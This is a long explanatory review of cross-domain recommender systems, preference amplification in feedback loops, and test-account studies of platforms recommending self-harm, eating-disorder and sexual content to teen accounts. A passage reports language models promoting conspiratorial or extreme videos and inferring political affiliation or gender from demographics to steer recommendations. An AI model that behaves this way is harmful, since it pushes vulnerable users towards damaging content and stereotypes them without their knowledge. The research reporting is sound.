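Suppose the source is a fitness app, the target is a recipe site, and a new visitor's converted profile is (0.2, 0.6), where the second number happens to reflect low-calorie food. A low-calorie recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56, while a rich one at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. The site can compute these scores even though the visitor has never opened a recipe. If a content encoder produced the recipes' vectors, nobody else needs to have opened them either. The system needs shared users only to learn f.

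The source platform doesn't have to share anyone's history. *Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation with Representation-Level User Transfer* (Samra, Sukhorukov and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that transfers information from a music service to a shopping site through 47,976 shared users. An encoder compresses each person's listening into one vector. A small network converts that vector to the format of the shopping vectors and adds it to every product in the person's shopping history. The paper reports better predictions across its experiments, even for people who appeared only in the target domain. This design keeps the raw listening data private, but the shopping site still receives a summary of what the music service inferred from it.

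In *Social Knowledge for Cross-Domain User Preference Modeling*, Lotan, Solomon and colleagues (2026) measured how far tastes carry across 14 categories of popular Twitter accounts, including musicians, politicians and car makers. They represented each user as the average of the vectors of the accounts that user followed. In their strictest test, they predicted which accounts a person followed in one category using only the accounts that person followed in the other 13. The predictions scored 12% higher on average than a ranking by popularity, where a higher score means that the accounts a person follows are nearer the top. The gain was 51% for television shows and zero for fashion, while the predictions for car makers scored 8% lower than the popularity ranking. Ten followed accounts were enough to reach 99% of the average score.

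This is good evidence that a short list of harmless interests can predict tastes in a different category. But everyone in the test followed at least one of the candidate accounts in the target category, so the test measured which musicians a person would prefer, not whether they wanted to hear about musicians at all. Predicting whether a fitness enthusiast wants any extreme-dieting videos means predicting interest in the category itself, which is probably harder.

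### When the source makes predictions worse

Negative transfer occurs when adding data from other domains makes predictions in the target domain worse. *Federated Graph Learning for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2024) reports this in four existing methods, including a well-known one that maps profiles between domains. The methods predicted people's taste in books on Amazon less accurately when they also used data from other product categories. They did worse with 16 domains than with four or eight.

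Not everything in a user's history reflects an interest. *The Devil is in the Sources!* (2024) points out that people inevitably interact with some items by accident or at random, and that most methods transfer this behaviour along with the rest. If someone opens one fasting video by mistake, a system could treat it as an interest when recommending content in a new domain.

Engineers have a strong incentive to remove negative transfer, and doing so should also remove some harmful recommendations that are based on noise. But "negative" refers only to accuracy, and DiResta did not object to Facebook's suggestions for being inaccurate. A platform that checked only for negative transfer would fix a wrong prediction that a fitness enthusiast likes gardening, but keep a correct prediction that they will watch extreme-dieting videos.

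### One profile for many purposes

Large platforms run many models, and building a separate profile for each takes a lot of resources. Fazelnia and colleagues described in 2024 how Spotify instead builds one general-purpose profile of 120 numbers for each of more than 600 million users. The inputs include the user's country, devices and any artists they chose when signing up, as well as averages of the vectors of the tracks they played over the past week, month and six months. One neural network compresses these inputs into the 120 numbers, and a second reconstructs the inputs from them. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the profile summarises the person instead of serving one prediction.

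Other models then use the profile for their own tasks. One that predicts whether a user will follow an artist became 3.8% more accurate when the general profile replaced features engineers selected by hand. In a live test, performance was similar and costs were much lower. For people in their first four hours on Spotify who had chosen some artists, the profile predicted listening 26% more accurately than popularity did. For established users, it was only 1.8% more accurate than averaging the vectors of the tracks they had played. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from the track vectors, and the main benefit of the general profile may be convenience.

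Once a profile contains an inference about a user, that inference can affect the recommendations of every model that uses the profile, including models that engineers later build for other kinds of content. Spotify's design allows podcast and music listening to feed into the same profile, but the published tests cover only music.

### Transfer without shared users

Unrelated companies usually can't tell which users they share. In *Breaking the 'Information Silo'*, Mayo, Unger and Bauman (2026) avoid this problem by describing users in words. They tested a system called SPHERE on Amazon book reviews, the book site Goodreads and the games platform Steam, with about 10,000 users from each.

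SPHERE first has a language model read sample histories from two domains and propose traits that apply to both. For games and books, the model proposed seven, including the need for novelty, tolerance for long commitments and "attraction to tension, risk, and antagonism". The model then describes every user in two sentences that refer to these traits, without titles or words such as "player" or "book". An encoder turns each description into a vector. For each user in the target domain, SPHERE finds the 5 to 50 people in the source domain whose descriptions are most similar, averages their vectors, and gives the average to an ordinary recommender as an extra input.

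Mayo and colleagues tested 18 combinations of domains and recommenders. The ranking of the correct item in the top ten improved in all of them, by between 3.9% and 21.4%, and 16 of the improvements were statistically significant. Accuracy was low to start with, so the largest gain only raised a score from 0.018 to 0.022 out of 1. Similar domains didn't consistently work better than dissimilar ones. For example, with two of the three recommenders, data from Steam improved predictions on Goodreads more than data from Amazon's book reviews did.

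Some of this gain came from describing users in terms of general traits, which can help even without people from another domain. On Goodreads, one recommender improved by 9.2% when SPHERE used only a description of the user's own Goodreads history, compared with 6.3% and 6.7% when it used people from Amazon and Steam. But similar people from another domain sometimes add a lot more. On Amazon, the same recommender gained only 1.8% from the user's own description and 13.4% from people on Goodreads.

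A trait can connect categories that have no viewers, words or images in common. For example, an attraction to antagonism might fit a strategy game, a crime novel and videos of street fights. Mayo and colleagues tested only books and games, so the link to street fights is speculation, but no step in their method would rule it out.

### Recommenders that use language models

Language models can also produce recommendations directly. Lotan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of 12 accounts a person followed, and its ranking of accounts in other categories was 13% better than its ranking without the names. In other systems, a language model writes a summary of the user for a second model to use. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes this as a shift from opaque vectors to profiles that people can read. It also demonstrates that ordinary language models can infer a person's private attributes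 from the ads that platforms show them, including ads they may have ignored.

*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a prompt for GPT-4o to recommend ten autobiographies for a 55-year-old male farmer from Oklahoma. With prompts like this, which didn't mention politics, the model tended to infer a political affiliation from gender, age and location, then chose books to match. When it recommended fashion for people whose gender wasn't stated, it inferred gender from age and job title. These examples show that an inferred trait can determine what a model recommends, but not how often this happens.

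The same process could lead from a harmless interest to a harmful category. For example, a language model might summarise a history of marathon-training videos as "values discipline and control over the body". A second model that reads only the summary might then rate a video about extreme fasting as a good match. A person could read the summary and spot the problem, which is much harder with 120 unlabelled numbers. The summary might also be wrong. *EchoTrace* (2026) hypothesises that language models add preferences that a user's history doesn't support, and that these then enter the data used to train later recommenders.

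Some of a language model's recommendations don't depend on the user. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models picked posts to recommend without any information about the readers. Posts about news and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the posts they picked than among those they didn't, and the picked posts generally used more negative language. An experiment on transfer therefore needs a control in which the model receives no profile. Without one, researchers could mistake the model's general preference for negative posts for an inference about the user.

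### Harmful recommendations from language models

Ghasemian and colleagues tested whether language models promote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. Automated accounts replayed real viewing histories from American adults, and YouTube recommended lists of 30 videos in response. Three language models and a content encoder, which ranked videos by similarity, then reordered each list to suit the last ten videos watched. The main results concern right-leaning histories.

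| Method of ranking | Chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video outranks another candidate |
|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 48% |
| Content encoder | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 | 61–62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% |

A random order would give 50%. The content encoder promoted these videos most, and two of the three language models also promoted them, but less. GPT-5.6 Sol may have built-in restrictions, since it refused 590 of 600 requests to emphasise partisan content in another experiment. When Ghasemian and colleagues added an instruction to vary the recommendations and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos, all three models ranked such videos lower than YouTube had.

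The promotion applied to people whose histories already contained conspiratorial or extreme videos. It is evidence that matching recommendations more closely to a person's history can mean more harmful content for people who already watch it, but it does not show that watching harmless content leads to harmful recommendations. The labels were also rough, as human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the classifier's decisions to label a video conspiratorial or extreme.

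Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, define harm in relation to the individual. They took requests for film recommendations from Reddit and used a language model to infer something each person would want to avoid, such as gore or self-harm. This content appeared in 35% of the top five films recommended by GPT-5.2, 45% for GPT-4 and 54% for an older neural recommender. The rate was about 1% for a small language model they trained to respect these sensitivities. The other systems' failure is almost the reverse of harmful transfer, because they didn't act on a trait that should have protected the user. The result also suggests that inferring sensitive traits can prevent harm as well as cause it.

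A third study, *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to identify films that might harm someone with suicidal thoughts, then simulated recommendations from a standard system. These films made up about 9% of the system's top ten recommendations, however vulnerable the simulated user was, because the system received no information about vulnerability. The language model had flagged 18% of the catalogue, so a random selection would have included about twice as many of these films.

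### Effects on fairness and diversity

Cross-domain transfer can have side effects even when no harmful content is involved. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether it serves men and women equally well, using articles and videos from the Chinese service QQ Browser. Recommendation quality differed more between the two groups with transfer than when they trained a recommender on the target domain alone. Across five transfer methods, the top ten recommendations contained 20% to 27% of the items that users engaged with in the test data, and the gap between men and women in that share ranged from about 4 to 11 percentage points.

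Zhao and colleagues identify two causes. A gap in the source domain can carry over, and the extra information from transfer can help one group more than the other. When they minimised the gap in the source domain, the gap in the target domain shrank but remained wider than it was without transfer. They also prove an upper limit on the target gap that rises with the source gap. Transfer can therefore make recommendations less fair, although they note that it reduces the gap under some conditions.

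The same group looked at diversity in Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2027), *Beyond Knowledge Transfer*. In data from Amazon, switching on the link between domains consistently made recommendations less diverse. The reduction was generally larger when they gave the system less of each user's history in the target domain. They explain this with a simple model of a person who is active only in the target domain:

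p = λq + (1 − λ)r

Here p is the mix of items the person receives, q is the mix that suits the shared users, r is the mix that the person's own behaviour supports, and λ is the weight of the transferred information. If λ is 0.7 for everyone, any two such people have at least 70% of their mix in common, whatever their own tastes. Zhao and colleagues did not estimate λ for real systems, so the formula illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

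If the same holds for harmful content, the tastes of shared users would affect newcomers most, because newcomers have little behaviour of their own to outweigh what the system learned from shared users. Those shared users may be unusual, as the adults who followed only young gymnasts probably were.

### Harmful content as the target domain

These cross-domain experiments predict people's taste in things like books, games, shopping and popular Twitter accounts, but not in harmful content. A search of preprints found no study that uses people's interest in harmless content to predict their interest in harmful content. The closest is *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media* (2023), which uses recommendation algorithms to estimate how vulnerable users are to hate speech but doesn't test whether harmless interests in a separate domain predict that vulnerability.

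The claim that these methods can also transfer preferences to harmful content is therefore an inference from general transfer. The inference is reasonable because the methods use the same calculation whatever the target contains. A mapping between profiles will carry over any association that helps prediction, unless engineers add a rule to stop it.

Transfer to harmful content may be weaker than the experiments on books and games found. Few people engage with most kinds of harmful content, so a system would have few shared users to learn a mapping from. Platforms also remove some of the material before it builds up a record of engagement. Transfer varied greatly even between harmless categories, with large gains for television shows and losses for car makers. An interest in exercise may predict an interest in extreme dieting well while gaming predicts an interest in extremism badly, or the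 reverse. Platforms could test this by hiding people's history with harmful content from the system and checking whether the rest of their history predicts it.

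## How repeated recommendations strengthen an interest

Shared audiences and shared profiles can explain why a recommender shows a fitness enthusiast one extreme-dieting video. The user's response then affects later recommendations through a feedback loop. The system recommends some videos, the user watches or skips each one, and the system updates the user's profile, which changes the scores of every video it could recommend next.

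As the loop repeats, the user's profile (the system's estimate of what they like) can change, and so can their actual taste. Someone who has always enjoyed boxing may see more boxing videos each week because the estimate is becoming more accurate. Someone else may come to enjoy boxing because the videos kept appearing. The two feeds could look identical, but the recommender helped create the interest only in the second case.

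The estimate can also move away from the person's taste. In a summary of its research, Facebook asks what happens when a system gives too much weight to interactions that don't reflect the user's real preferences. For example, someone might watch a disturbing clip out of alarm.

### A model in which interests keep growing

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model in which the estimate and the taste affect each other. It uses matrix factorisation, so an item's score is again s = u·x. The system turns the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item:

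σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero means a 50% chance, and higher scores bring the chance closer to 100%. The system then picks an item at random, with better odds for higher scores. The formula for these odds is called softmax:

f(x) = e^(βs) / (the sum of e^(βs) over all items)

The number β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. In the invented example from earlier, a workout tutorial scored 0.90, a crash-diet clip 0.70 and a chess lesson 0.08. If these were the only three videos, the odds would be:

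| β | Workout tutorial | Crash-diet clip | Chess lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

The model's main assumption concerns the user. The true chance that the user likes an item is

π(x) = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s), where r(s) = K·s·e^(−s²)

The paper calls r the drift function, meaning drift in taste rather than in the mix of recommendations. It has the same sign as the score. The constant K, about 2.33, makes its highest value 1, which it reaches at a score of about 0.7. Beyond that it falls back towards zero, because the paper assumes that people with firm opinions rarely change them. The user's sensitivity, γ, is between 0 and 1. The factor α equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps π between 0 and 1. The model therefore has people liking what suits them a little more than the system predicts, and everything else a little less.

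After each response, the system corrects the profile in proportion to its error:

new u = u + η·(y − σ(s))·x

Here y is 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not, and η is the step size. On average y equals π(x), so the average error is γ·α·r(s). Averaging over all the items that the system might have shown gives the expected update:

expected new u = u + η·Σ f(x)·γ·α·r(s)·x

This update lengthens the profile u if the items are varied enough that at least one has a nonzero score. Each item contributes a positive number times r(s)·s to the inner product of the change with u. Because r(s) has the same sign as s, no contribution is negative, and any item with a nonzero score makes the total positive. Adding a change whose inner product with u is positive makes u longer.

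The model's only fixed point, meaning a profile that the loop leaves unchanged, is a profile of all zeros. It is unstable because any small change to it starts the growth. Kalimeris and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, when item features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero at each step.

The simplest case has one item with x = 1, a step size of 1, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a starting profile of 0.50.

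| Round | Profile | Predicted chance of a like | True chance | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 79% | +0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 66% | 83% | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 70% | 84% | +0.15 |

The profile never stops growing, but its growth soon becomes very slow. Once the profile reaches 2, each round adds only about 0.005. In this small example, most of the change happens in the first few rounds, so the lack of a stable fixed point is less alarming than it sounds.

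### How liking a harmless item raises a harmful item's score

The same update changes the scores of items that the user has never seen. If a user likes a harmless item x, the score of a harmful item h becomes

new score of h = old score + η·(1 − σ(s))·(h·x)

A like on the harmless item raises the harmful item's score whenever h·x, the inner product of the two items' vectors, is positive. In the example, the workout tutorial's vector is (0.9, 0.3) and the crash-diet clip's is (0.2, 0.9), so their inner product is 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.45. The predicted chance of liking the tutorial is 71%, so with a step size of 1, a like raises the crash-diet clip's score by (1 − 0.71) × 0.45 = 0.13, from 0.70 to 0.83.

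But if the user skips the tutorial, the crash-diet clip's score falls by 0.71 × 0.45 = 0.32, to 0.38. A skip changes the score more than a like does here because the system predicted a 71% chance of a like. If the user likes such tutorials exactly 71% of the time, the rises and falls cancel out on average. The clip's score keeps rising only if the user likes tutorials more often than predicted. That could happen because the account is new and the estimate is still too low, in which case the score stops rising once the estimate is accurate. It could also happen because the user's taste keeps growing, as the model assumes.

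### What the result depends on

If sensitivity is zero, the system's predictions are already correct and the expected update is zero for any profile. The endless growth therefore comes from an assumption about people, not from the loop alone.

The assumption is also odd because the model defines the user's taste relative to the system's current estimate. However far the profile grows, the user's taste stays slightly above that estimate. If a person instead always liked 80% of boxing videos, the profile in the one-item case would rise to about 1.39, where the predicted chance is also 80%, and then stop.

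If repetition bored people instead of strengthening their interest, r would have the opposite sign. In the one-item case, the profile would shrink from 0.50 to 0.33 to 0.18, and zero would be a stable fixed point.

Psychologists have evidence that repeated exposure can either strengthen or weaken a preference. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews research on the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more as they become familiar. In work on advertising and audiovisual content, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The same review describes hedonic adaptation, in which people return to a baseline after a temporary change. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites an analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles in which liking first rose with exposure and then fell as people had too much of the same thing.

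Evidence from a video platform suggests that repeatedly recommending similar videos bores users, at least in the short run. *CIRS* (2022) studied 7,176 users and measured their satisfaction by how much of each video they watched and how long they spent in the comments. Satisfaction with a video dropped when the system had recently recommended more videos like it, or had left less time between them. A taste could still grow over months, since a person can tire of boxing videos tonight and still like them more next year.

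Other models make different assumptions. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), repeatedly recommending one item moves a user's preferences all the way to that item if they initially liked it even slightly, and to its exact opposite if they disliked it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead assumes that people notice what a recommender is doing and deliberately avoid some content, and cites large surveys as support. Whether a model produces growth, reversal or a return to normal depends on which of these assumptions it starts with, so only data on real users can show what actually happens. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) considers how to reduce harm when preferences change.

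### Simulations and an experiment at Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues ran their model on 100,000 artificial items and on real ratings of about 10,000 films and 1,000 songs. The profiles grew, consistent with the proof. Predicted chances of a like moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest. Recommendations concentrated on the items that best matched the starting profile, and did so faster when β was high. When the simulation updated profiles from random batches of 30 responses instead of exact averages, the profiles still grew, but the concentration was less clear and varied widely between runs.

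In another simulation, between 0.1% and 1% of the items in the catalogue were problematic and the rest were ordinary. The problematic items' share of recommendations kept rising, even at 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the user's starting profile acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones, and the researchers suggest that borderline content might do the same on a real platform.

The simulation is weak evidence that harmless interests lead to harmful content, because its set-up made it almost certain that users would be led there. Each problematic item had a value of at least 0.8 on all 15 features, ordinary items had at most 0.8, and the simulated users began with a positive number on every feature. Every problematic item therefore scored at least as high for these users as any ordinary one from the beginning. The simulation shows that a recommender can find rare items for somebody who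 is already inclined towards them, but it can't show how often an interest in fitness amounts to such an inclination.

The researchers also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They used a classifier to find users who, in an average week, saw probable borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos. This nudity was mild enough to comply with Facebook's rules. The researchers multiplied the recommender's scores for such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less borderline nudity than the second, and its interactions with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

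The result is good evidence that a platform can show heavy viewers less borderline material without losing engagement. It is much weaker evidence for the model, because the experiment didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed. The rise in engagement suggests that the system had overestimated these users' interest in the videos, since engagement might be expected to fall if they had come to want them. But people may watch borderline nudity without wanting to like it or comment on it publicly, so interactions could rise even if users missed the videos.

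### Instagram accounts for 13-year-olds

A tester who follows a fixed rule can show how a recommendation system's estimate of their interests changes while their behaviour stays the same. The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024) describes more than a dozen manual tests, run over seven months ending in June 2024. Reporters and a computer scientist at Northeastern University separately opened Instagram accounts with ages listed as 13. They watched moderately racy Reels, such as videos of women dancing seductively, to the end and scrolled past comedy, cars and stunts. They didn't follow anyone, search for anything, or like, save or click on any video.

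Watching and skipping were enough to change the feeds. Adult sex-content creators appeared in as little as three minutes. Promotions for such creators dominated the feeds in less than 20 minutes, and the comedy and stunts had largely disappeared after a few short sessions.

The tests started from borderline content, however, because Instagram included racy clips in the feeds from the start. Meta's own guidelines said that Instagram should not recommend sexually suggestive content to users of any age unless they followed the account that posted it. The test accounts therefore moved from borderline to explicit material, which is a smaller shift than from harmless content such as gymnastics.

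Laura Edelson, the computer scientist, published scores for one pair of test personas in *Teen Experiences on Social Media*. Each 30-second window received an average rating from 0 (not racy) to 2 (sexually explicit). The averages over the first 40 minutes were:

| Platform | Aged 23 | Aged 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| TikTok | 0.54 | 0.05 |

On TikTok, adult test accounts that watched racy videos received more of them. Teen accounts that behaved identically almost never saw such videos, even when one of them searched for sex-content creators, followed them and liked their videos. A TikTok engineer attributed this to stricter standards for minors' feeds and a greater willingness to exclude acceptable videos by mistake. Snapchat didn't recommend similar material to teen accounts either. A feedback loop can only strengthen an interest with the videos available to it,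 so the difference between the platforms may come more from what they allow in teenagers' feeds than from how they rank it.

Edelson also swiped away as quickly as possible from Reels that appeared to sexualise young girls, but they kept appearing. One possible reason is that, under the update rule, skipping a video lowers its score and those of similar videos, but watching other racy videos in full raises those scores again.

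Edelson notes that the published scores come from one pair of personas, though other tests gave similar results. Edelson says many more are needed. People also struggle to follow a rule perfectly, and Edelson admits to lingering on videos of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour.

Meta called the tests "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". Like Meta's similar reply to the 2023 test, this is a fair objection to claims about how common such feeds are. But some evidence about real users comes from Meta itself. According to The Wall Street Journal, an internal analysis from 2022 found that teenagers saw three times as many prohibited posts containing nudity as users over 30 did. The analysis doesn't show how much of that gap came from the feedback loop. It suggested that the most effective remedy would be a separate recommender for teenagers, which Meta had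 not built.

### Whether people's tastes change

Test accounts can't show whether a real teenager would get bored, leave the app or come to want more of the same. Several large experiments published since 2025 have followed real users, but none tested whether a harmless interest led to a harmful one.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a small change can alter recommendations for weeks. It studied a large Chinese short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed by promoting clips of celebrities telling them to sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the system raised the scores of these clips for a randomly chosen group of users until each had been shown one. This was a tiny change, since users typically received about 400 videos a day. Late-night use in the group rose by 14.75% that week compared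 with the control group, and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

The mix of recommendations changed too. Games made up 3.9% of the control group's recommendations, and the campaign raised that share by about 0.15 percentage points. Anime and sports also gained, while books and cars lost. To separate the system's behaviour from the users', Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user plays

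A category's share of recommendations tended to rise more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown, but this increase was spread across nearly all categories and didn't depend on how often they had appeared with celebrity videos. If the clips had given people a new taste for celebrities and related subjects, plays should have risen most for those subjects. The researchers conclude that the system had mainly revised its estimate of users' interests after detecting one it had underserved.

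This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not inspect the profiles directly. The platform also uses the time of day to rank videos, so more viewing at night may account for some of the change in the mix of recommendations. Even so, the experiment suggests that one harmless clip can affect recommendations in other categories long after a person has watched it.

Other experiments suggest that tastes are harder to change. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for 2 million users and left it unchanged for 6 million. Over a month, users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer. Their chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing one rose by 18%. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in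 political attitudes between the groups, and was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. If people shared these posts only because the recommender supplied them, sharing should have fallen as much as viewing. The estimate comes from a model that assumes each user's underlying taste is fixed, so we can't conclude from it that tastes don't change.

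People who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts are the most relevant to the path from harmless to harmful material. The random feed showed them about 13 toxic posts in the month, compared with 10 in the control group, but they didn't share any more of them. This is evidence against the idea that exposure alone quickly makes people want such posts, but three extra posts in a month is very little additional exposure.

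Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network on which researchers can run their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but what they posted, liked or shared did not change significantly.

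The best evidence that a recommender can change people themselves comes from an experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political attitudes.

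Gauthier and colleagues think much of this asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. People who find new accounts through the algorithm keep following them after they turn it off, so they still see those accounts' posts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

If the asymmetry is real, experiments that remove personalisation may underestimate its earlier effects. The Indian users had already spent time with a personalised feed, and a month of random posts might not undo those effects. But political opinions differ from a taste for a kind of video, and the effects on X were modest even after seven weeks. Researchers could directly test whether recommendations create an interest in self-harm or extremist content only by showing more of it to people who hadn't asked for it. Few ethics boards would approve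 that, so most of the evidence will probably continue to come from studies that remove such content.

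## From fitness, dieting and low mood to self-harm and eating disorder content

Test accounts let researchers see what a platform would recommend to a struggling teenager without showing harmful content to a real one. Journalists and campaign groups have run many such tests, mostly with accounts registered as belonging to 13-year-olds.

These tests have similar headlines, but their accounts started very differently. Some did little more than scroll, while others searched for slang known mainly within eating disorder communities. When an account searches for eating disorder videos and then receives more of them, the recommender has reinforced an interest the account had already declared. This could be dangerous for someone who is ill, but it isn't evidence that a fitness enthusiast would receive the same videos. A test's value as evidence of preference transfer therefore depends largely on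 how its accounts started.

### A single search

The mildest starting point was a one-word search, which Hand describes in *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning*. In early 2026, the British radio station LBC opened two TikTok accounts, posing as a boy and a girl of 13. On the boy's account, supposedly a football fan's, LBC only viewed what the feed suggested. On the girl's, it searched once for an everyday word meaning thin, chosen to suggest an interest in diet and fitness. Within minutes, videos that glorified anorexia or made light of bulimia filled the girl's feed.

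Before the search, LBC had found offensive material there, including racist comedy, but Hand mentions no eating disorder videos from that period. This before-and-after comparison is decent evidence that the search changed the feed. The boy's account is a weaker comparison because it differed in gender and supposed home town as well as in the search. Its feed contained a lot of sexual material unsuitable for a 13-year-old, but Hand doesn't mention eating disorder videos there either.

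A search for a word for thinness is a less harmless starting point than a workout clip, because some people who search for it presumably want the videos that appeared, and a recommender that learns from their behaviour would treat the word as a sign of that interest. LBC relied on its reporters' judgement of which videos were harmful and didn't publish a count, so its test suggests that a mild signal can lead to harmful videos but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

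TikTok said that it removes 99% of harmful content before anyone reports it, and that it was reviewing the posts LBC had found. The 99% figure is for the whole platform, not for any one user's feed. If people posted a million harmful videos and TikTok promptly removed 99% of them, 10,000 would remain. A few hundred of those would fill an evening's viewing for a user who the recommender predicts will watch them.

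### Workout videos and looksmaxxing

The most detailed test that began with fitness content is in *The Looks Trap*, a late 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until 2026). The report covers looksmaxxing, an online subculture in which young men try to become as attractive as possible. Much of the advice is about exercise or skincare, but some influencers promote unregulated drugs and dangerous ways of changing the body.

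The Center opened six TikTok accounts for 13-year-old boys, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts. Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes*, writes that the researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. Clubic describes a sequence that was less innocent:

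| Phase | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| First hour | Scrolled through the For You feed and liked videos about physique, looksmaxxing or self-harm |
| Between the two hours | Made ten searches about looksmaxxing, some deliberately misspelled, and followed accounts from the subculture |
| Second hour | Scrolled again and liked only harmful content |

According to Elbadil's *خوارزميات تيك توك تعرض مراهقين لمحتوى خطير حول صورة الجسد*, the Center sorted posts into body image, looksmaxxing, harmful looksmaxxing and self-harm.

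In the second hour, seven in ten recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's rules. TikTok recommended three times as much harmful looksmaxxing content as in the first hour and 19 times as much content about suicide and self-harm.

The 19-fold rise is the figure most likely to mislead. *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that the rise came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". They did this by searching for looksmaxxing, following its influencers and liking only harmful videos. The figure therefore compares an hour when the account had shown a mixed interest with an hour after it had shown a much stronger and more harmful one. A recommender could produce the same rise by reinforcing the interests an account had shown, without transferring anything from fitness.

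The rise also started from a low base. In the second hour, each account saw a post that broke the rules about every 29 seconds, or roughly 124 per account and 745 across all six. If every self-harm post broke the rules, there were at most 745 of them in that hour and, given the size of the rise, at most about 39 in the first. That would be around 1% of what TikTok showed the accounts in the first hour. The true share was probably lower, since many of the 745 posts must have been about looksmaxxing instead.

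The increase was also uneven. Faisal reports that three of the six accounts reached what the researchers called a rabbit hole of self-harm content towards the end, while one account received no suicide or self-harm posts. All six had followed much the same script, so the feedback loop may have amplified small early differences, such as which videos happened to appear.

The first few minutes are more relevant to transfer, because the accounts had shown little interest in anything by then. One account received a self-harm video within five minutes, and one received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight. These are the fastest times among six accounts, so they are not typical. If each account had received one self-harm video at a random moment in the first hour, the earliest of the six would have arrived after 8.6 minutes on average. An early video on one account is therefore less surprising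 than it sounds.

It also isn't clear that an interest in fitness had anything to do with those early videos. TikTok might have shown them to any new account belonging to a 13-year-old boy. To find out, the Center would have needed some accounts that liked only cooking or football videos. To explain the second hour, it could have copied each account's first-hour history onto another account and continued with only workout clips. If self-harm content had also risen on the copies, that would have been strong evidence of transfer.

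TikTok told Wired that accounts designed to watch only looksmaxxing videos don't behave like real teenagers, and pointed to its moderation, safety settings for teenagers and keyword filters for parents. Most boys presumably do watch other things, but that doesn't explain why so many videos that broke TikTok's rules were available to accounts for 13-year-olds. In preliminary findings, the European Commission also criticised TikTok over similar spirals of diet and weight-loss videos, saying the company had misjudged the risk to minors' mental health.

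A shared audience could explain a link between looksmaxxing and self-harm. The Center analysed more than 4.6 million comments under the videos and found teenagers who described deep dissatisfaction with their appearance, and some who encouraged others to try dangerous practices. If many of these people also watch videos about self-harm, collaborative filtering could connect the two subjects. The comments can't confirm this, because they don't show what else the commenters watched.

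### From sadness to suicide

Feeling sad and watching videos about it are both ordinary. For *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International opened TikTok accounts for French teenagers and signalled an interest in sadness or mental health struggles. TikTok was recommending depressive content after less than an hour of scrolling. Within three to four hours, the accounts had received videos that romanticised suicide or showed young people saying they intended to end their lives. Some of the videos included information about methods.

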